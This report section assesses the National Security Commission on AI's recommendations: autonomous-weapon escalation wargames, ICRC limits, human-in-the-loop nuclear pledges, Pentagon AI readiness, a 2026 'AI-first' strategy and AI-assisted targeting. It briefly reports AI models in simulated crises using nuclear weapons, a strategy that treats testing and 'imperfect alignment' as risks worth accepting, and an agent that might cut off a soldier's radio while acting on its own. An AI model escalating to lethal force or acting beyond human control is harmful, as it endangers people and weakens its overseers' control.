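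China's AI next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of it, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The two countries responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at both fleets, which withdrew with casualties, and declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

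RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. It also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

The moves point at least as much to causes other than speed. The Americans misread the one-ship blockade because they did not understand the AI's reasoning, and a slow AI could have puzzled them just as much. China also found it easy to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft. Humans seem to have deliberately chosen to sink the submarine. Speed may have mattered more within the moves than this account can convey, but the game is better evidence that AI can cause misunderstandings than that speed alone is the danger.

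In the game, the United States and Japan mostly kept people in charge of decisions and sent machines to do the fighting, which RAND considered less escalatory. China did the opposite. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation pointed out that the United States and Japan, the more cautious side, ended up passive, while China chose when to escalate. A supporter of the Commission could fairly cite this against anyone who thinks human control has no disadvantages.

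All this comes from one exploratory game, and other players might have stopped at the blockade. Newer games with AI models as the players have not settled the question. Kenneth Payne found that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of his simulations, as League and Dawson (2026) note in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. In their own game, models playing two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute kept finding ways out of the crisis until League and Dawson gave one state the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its terms. Then the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson tested three set-ups with a few runs of each, so they could not tell whether the goal or some other feature of their design explained the difference from Payne's results. Their paper does not mention the Commission, and it studies AI judgment rather than speed.

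Speed may also matter less for nuclear war than for a clash at sea. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare among several risks, but holds that stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the means to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that is sure it can retaliate has less need to act on an alarm that may be false.

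### The Red Cross's case for limits

The Commission treated speed as a reason to give machines more of the work, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, sees it as a reason to restrict them. The Just Security article sets out the ICRC's position in reply to the Commission, starting with how autonomous weapons work. A person who activates one does not pick a specific target, and so doesn't know exactly what, where or when it will strike. The laws of war require people to judge whether an attack would harm too many civilians. An unpredictable weapon makes that judgment harder, and may speed up the process "beyond human control".

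The ICRC wanted strict limits on which autonomous weapons armies use and in what situations, with people able to supervise the weapons, intervene and switch them off. It also saw a possible moral case for excluding weapons that target people directly. The article noted that almost everyone agrees with the Commission about nuclear weapons, so the remaining question is what other constraints are necessary. On the prospects for a treaty, it pointed out that the Commission itself worried about rivals interpreting the law differently. Internationally agreed limits could help with that and might also reduce the risk of escalation.

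This does not answer the objection about verification. A limit on where an army may use a weapon is no easier to verify from the weapon's code than a ban would be, although some breaches would be visible on the battlefield.

The two sides disagree less about fast defences than the word "ban" suggests. ICRC (2026) describes autonomous weapons as already in use against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC worries that armies are loosening those constraints while adding AI and swarms, and it still calls for binding rules. Such rules would probably still allow a ship's defence against missiles. They would most restrict weapons that search for and attack people in towns, which the Commission's argument about machine speed does little to support.

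### What became of the safeguards

The Commission proposed safeguards of its own. Besides the nuclear pledge and the talks with rivals, it wanted common standards with allies and research on verification and on keeping autonomous weapons out of the wrong hands. It suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on a 1972 agreement about incidents at sea, and "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a system from escalating in certain situations until a person approved.

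Several of these ideas matched what arms control experts had told the Commission's representatives at a meeting organised by the Arms Control Association in November 2020. Klare, a critic of the Commission with little reason to flatter it, reported that it had adopted all of the experts' recommendations "in one form or another". That qualifier is important. The experts called for tripwires in advanced command systems, but the Commission wrote only that the United States, Russia and China "could" agree to build them, which does not commit the United States to acting alone.

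The nuclear pledge has made the most progress. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the Biden administration promised in October 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the Trump administration reaffirmed this in May 2026. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control in November 2024. Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan have all made similar statements, though the wording varies. The association mentions the Commission's recommendation but does not credit it with these commitments. As of July 2026, it knew of no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

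The Commission wrote in 2021 that China had resisted a formal security dialogue for nearly a decade. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that when Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan stressed that neither arrangement includes enforcement or verification, and compared them to the voluntary measures that the United States and the Soviet Union used to reduce misunderstandings. The arrangements are roughly what the Commission had asked for. The corresponding American talks with Russia stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

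Two months later, on 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had made a broader promise at their meeting in Shenzhen, agreeing that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

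The effect of the promise depends largely on what "involved" means. If a person must approve each shot, the promise would rule out the automatic mode that warships have used against missiles for decades, and the Commission's warning would apply in full. If an officer only has to switch the system on, both countries could keep nearly every weapon they have.

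## The goal of an AI-ready military by 2025 and what became of it

The Commission's goal of an AI-ready military by 2025 depended mainly on the American government, while its arms control proposals needed the cooperation of Russia and China. The Pentagon's record is therefore a fairer test of the Commission's programme than progress on arms control.

### What the goal required

In Chapter 3 of the Final Report, NSCAI defined an AI-ready Defense Department as one whose troops have "baseline digital literacy" and the infrastructure and software for "ubiquitous AI integration in training, exercises, and operations". This definition covers skills and equipment, so a department could meet it with AI that worked badly.

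Chapter 2 lists the foundations: a common digital infrastructure, a digitally literate workforce, and faster ways of buying, budgeting for and overseeing technology. NSCAI also told the department to give up weapons that were ill-suited to a war fought with AI. The plan set the same deadline for the foundations and for the readiness that depended on them, so it left no time to build the foundations first.

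By the end of 2021, the department had to set performance goals for AI and digital readiness and define the architecture of a network joining all the armed services. Data about a target usually passed from a sensor through a series of people to whoever could shoot at it. The network would carry that data between the services' systems under common standards, so that AI could do some of those people's work.

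Marine Corps Times (2021) reported that the Commission wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion. In *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021), Federal Budget IQ put the total for the Commission's government-wide proposals at more than $170 billion over several years. It called them "aspirational" because budget limits would stop Congress from approving them.

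But the Commission thought people were a bigger problem than money. It called the shortage of digital talent in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies "the greatest impediment to being AI-ready by 2025". It proposed a Digital Service Academy, a civilian reserve of technologists, and a digital corps for those already in government, modelled on the Army Medical Corps. Schmidt and Work wanted the government to build new sources of talent "from scratch", but a four-year academy that opened in autumn 2022 would not have graduated its first class until 2026, after the deadline.

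### Who could say whether the military was ready

American commanders routinely report whether their units have the people, equipment and training to fight. In a footnote, NSCAI asked for similar objectives for AI readiness, so that the Defense Department and the services could be held to account. It didn't say what share of troops should be digitally literate or how to test them.

According to ExecutiveGov, the Secretary of Defense was to set the goals, so the department would both define them and judge whether it had met them. The Commission dissolved before the first milestones were due.

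The idea of AI readiness was older than the Commission's deadline. The Defense Innovation Board's *Campaign for an AI Ready Force* proposed the term in 2019, when Schmidt chaired that board too, to describe "how well-poised the Department is" to use AI and respond to threats from it. Readiness in this sense is a matter of degree, and without a defined threshold nobody can strictly say whether the Pentagon met the deadline. One can still compare the separate requirements with what happened.

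| What the Commission wanted | The record |
|---|---|
| Reform led from the top | A chief AI office from February 2022, moved down a level in August 2025 |
| Readiness goals by the end of 2021 | An AI adoption strategy in 2023 and guidance for carrying it out in March 2024 |
| A joint network architecture by the end of 2021 | A first version of the network by early 2024 |
| AI teams at every combatant command (the headquarters that run US operations) | A programme to send data and AI teams to all 11, announced in June 2021 |
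| A digital academy and a civilian reserve | Neither created |
| $8 billion a year for defence AI research by 2025 | $1.8 billion for AI in the Pentagon's 2025 budget request |
| Faster purchasing | Hundreds of drones from the Replicator programme by August 2025, against a target of thousands |

### Offices, drones and people

In December 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks merged four organisations into the office of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, which began work within two months, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024). The new chief reported directly to Hicks, who later said this was intended to produce an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In August 2025 the department put the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, which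 added a layer between the chief and the deputy secretary.

Results came more slowly. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the office was behind schedule on work it was supposed to develop. At a U.S. Congress hearing in the 2023–24 session, the opening speaker told the Pentagon's technology chiefs that their orders on AI "seem to have made little progress" after a year. Some of the late work did get done. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, accepted that the March 2024 guidance met one of its earlier recommendations because the guidance provided for a yearly review of the AI strategy.

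The joint network did better than its missed deadline suggests. In May 2024 Radha Plumb, then the chief AI officer, listed the delivery of a first version among her office's achievements (MilitarySpot, 2024). The Commission had asked only for an architecture by the end of 2021, which is less valuable than usable software.

Replicator tested whether the Pentagon could buy quickly, though the Commission had not proposed it. Hicks announced in August 2023 that the programme would field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. According to press reports, it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline, though large American weapons programmes often take a decade to deliver anything.

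How Pentagon spending compares with the Commission's target depends on what counts as AI. The Pentagon's $1.8 billion request for AI for 2025 is far below the target, but for 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. Much of that would buy drones and other vehicles rather than AI research.

Progress was weakest on the workforce, where the Commission had seen the greatest need. Members of Congress introduced bills for a digital reserve in 2021 and 2023, but neither became law. GAO found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills, DefenseScoop reported. In response, the department promised new guidance in August 2024. GAO's earlier AI workforce recommendations were still open in May 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

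Lyskawa (2026) reported in *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* that the Pentagon also lost about 10 percent of its civilian staff in 2025 without consistently analysing the effect on readiness. How many AI specialists left is hard to know because the department had not identified which employees they were.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and set up seven projects, with progress reports due monthly and first demonstrations due within six months. The projects include a competition to find new ways of fighting with AI, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to help run battles, and the supply of commercial AI models to three million staff.

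Hegseth's main principle was "speed wins". He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not written into law, and he listed testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers". He told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define "alignment", which could mean that an AI system does what its users intend or that officials agree with one another.

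Unlike the Commission, Hegseth proposed a way to measure progress. The chief AI office would track how much people used each system and how it affected missions, and funding would depend mainly on those figures. Usage is much easier to measure than effect, and if the office relies on usage, a unit could protect its budget by using a poor tool often. Military exercises without meaningful use of AI also faced a funding review, which gives commanders a reason to include AI whether or not it helps.

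President Trump extended the approach to the intelligence agencies in June 2026 with memorandum NSPM-11. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

### AI in Operation Epic Fury

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. Its forces used Maven, a system that began as a Pentagon project in 2017. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) explains that Maven picks out objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. By the time of the campaign, it also included Anthropic's Claude. The Washington Post reported in March that the combined system had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

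American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, said that AI tools had reduced some work from hours or days to seconds, and that people still made the final decisions about what to hit.

These figures show that the military could use AI on a large scale in a war, which it could hardly have done in 2021, but not whether it chose the right targets. On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated target data. That doesn't establish that AI contributed to the mistake. People have made similar errors without it, as when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and officials blamed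 old maps. But fast targeting makes outdated data more dangerous, because people have less time to notice that a building's use has changed.

The campaign also showed how much the Pentagon depended on one supplier. The day before it began, Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products because the company had refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's January strategy had already demanded contracts that allow "any lawful use". The Pentagon had six months to switch, and its forces kept using Anthropic's Claude in the meantime. The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was still challenging this in court in October, according to Bot Mutiny.

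A newer tool may put more pressure on the people who check targets. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on a system built from AI agents and noted continuing concerns about how much power such agents have and who governs them. If the system offers ten targets in ten seconds and an officer needs five minutes to check each one, the checking takes 50 minutes. Making the software faster would then save almost no time unless the officer checks less carefully or more officers share the work.

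### Wide use and poor preparation

AI has also spread through the Pentagon's offices. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). That would help a department that had to send Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. But faster drafting is little evidence of readiness for war, and someone still has to check the reports for accuracy.

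GAO's October 2026 audit looked more directly at preparation by examining "Responsible AI", the department's name for its efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in April. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, during which time officials from four parts of the department ran into problems they thought it could have helped with.

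GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. For four projects, respondents said that none of the requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four respondents had not identified the operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that the projects included weapons for recognising targets. The Marine Corps said it lacked responsible-AI tools for classified networks, and the Air Force complained that companies did not reveal enough about how their models worked.

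Ten projects are too few to judge the whole department by, since it had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. The survey also found that nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or started to. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's new recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing problem.

### Did the deadline help?

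The chief AI office, the joint network and the teams at the combatant commands all followed the Final Report within about three years, which lends some support to the 2025 deadline. Annett and Giordano recount Michael's argument that the department historically used too little AI. If he is right, the pressure to hurry was useful even though the Pentagon missed several milestones. But the deadline was one of several influences. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and every army saw what cheap drones could do in the war in Ukraine. Even without the Commission, the Pentagon would probably have bought much more AI after 2022.

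Critics can cite GAO's findings as evidence that AI work moved too fast for testing and oversight to keep up, but Hegseth's January strategy did not cause the failures GAO found. GAO ran its survey in the summer of 2025, and the council stopped meeting more than a year before he issued the strategy. Officials blamed the lapse partly on work on guidance for generative AI, which suggests that new technology was arriving faster than a small staff could handle it. The strategy could make this worse by treating testing as a possible obstacle, but GAO collected most of its evidence too early to show whether it has.

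Speed and oversight need not conflict. The department's 2022 plan argued that people adopt AI sooner when they trust it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI", since testing shows operators what a system can and can't do. The Commission also wanted rigorous testing, and warned that operators would not use systems that routinely failed. But it told senior officials to "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies". Hegseth's strategy is much closer to that advice than to the Commission's calls for testing.

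### Echoes of the Commission's argument

Hegseth did not mention the Commission in his memorandum, and his argument only partly matches its own. He wanted AI to keep an American lead and make the armed forces more lethal, while the Commission warned about attacks too fast for people to defend against. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* calls AI "foundational to our readiness", which sounds like the 2021 goal, but it mostly promises faster decisions and better maintenance and logistics. These similarities don't show that the Commission influenced either document.

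Cyber officials come closest to repeating the Commission's warning. Several have said the military must put AI into network defence to counter "machine-speed" attacks, according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026). Their view may come from the AI-run attacks of 2025 and 2026 rather than from the Commission.

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of the Pentagon's networks, agreed in September 2026 that "static defenses" would not work against AI. But he also said that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, at its "potential peril". AI can now combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so operators can no longer leave them unpatched. He was criticising the state of infrastructure that the Commission wanted in place by 2025.

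Stanton also refused to let anyone release an AI agent on his networks without understanding what it does. An agent that changes a setting to stop an intruder might cut off the radio of an infantryman under fire.
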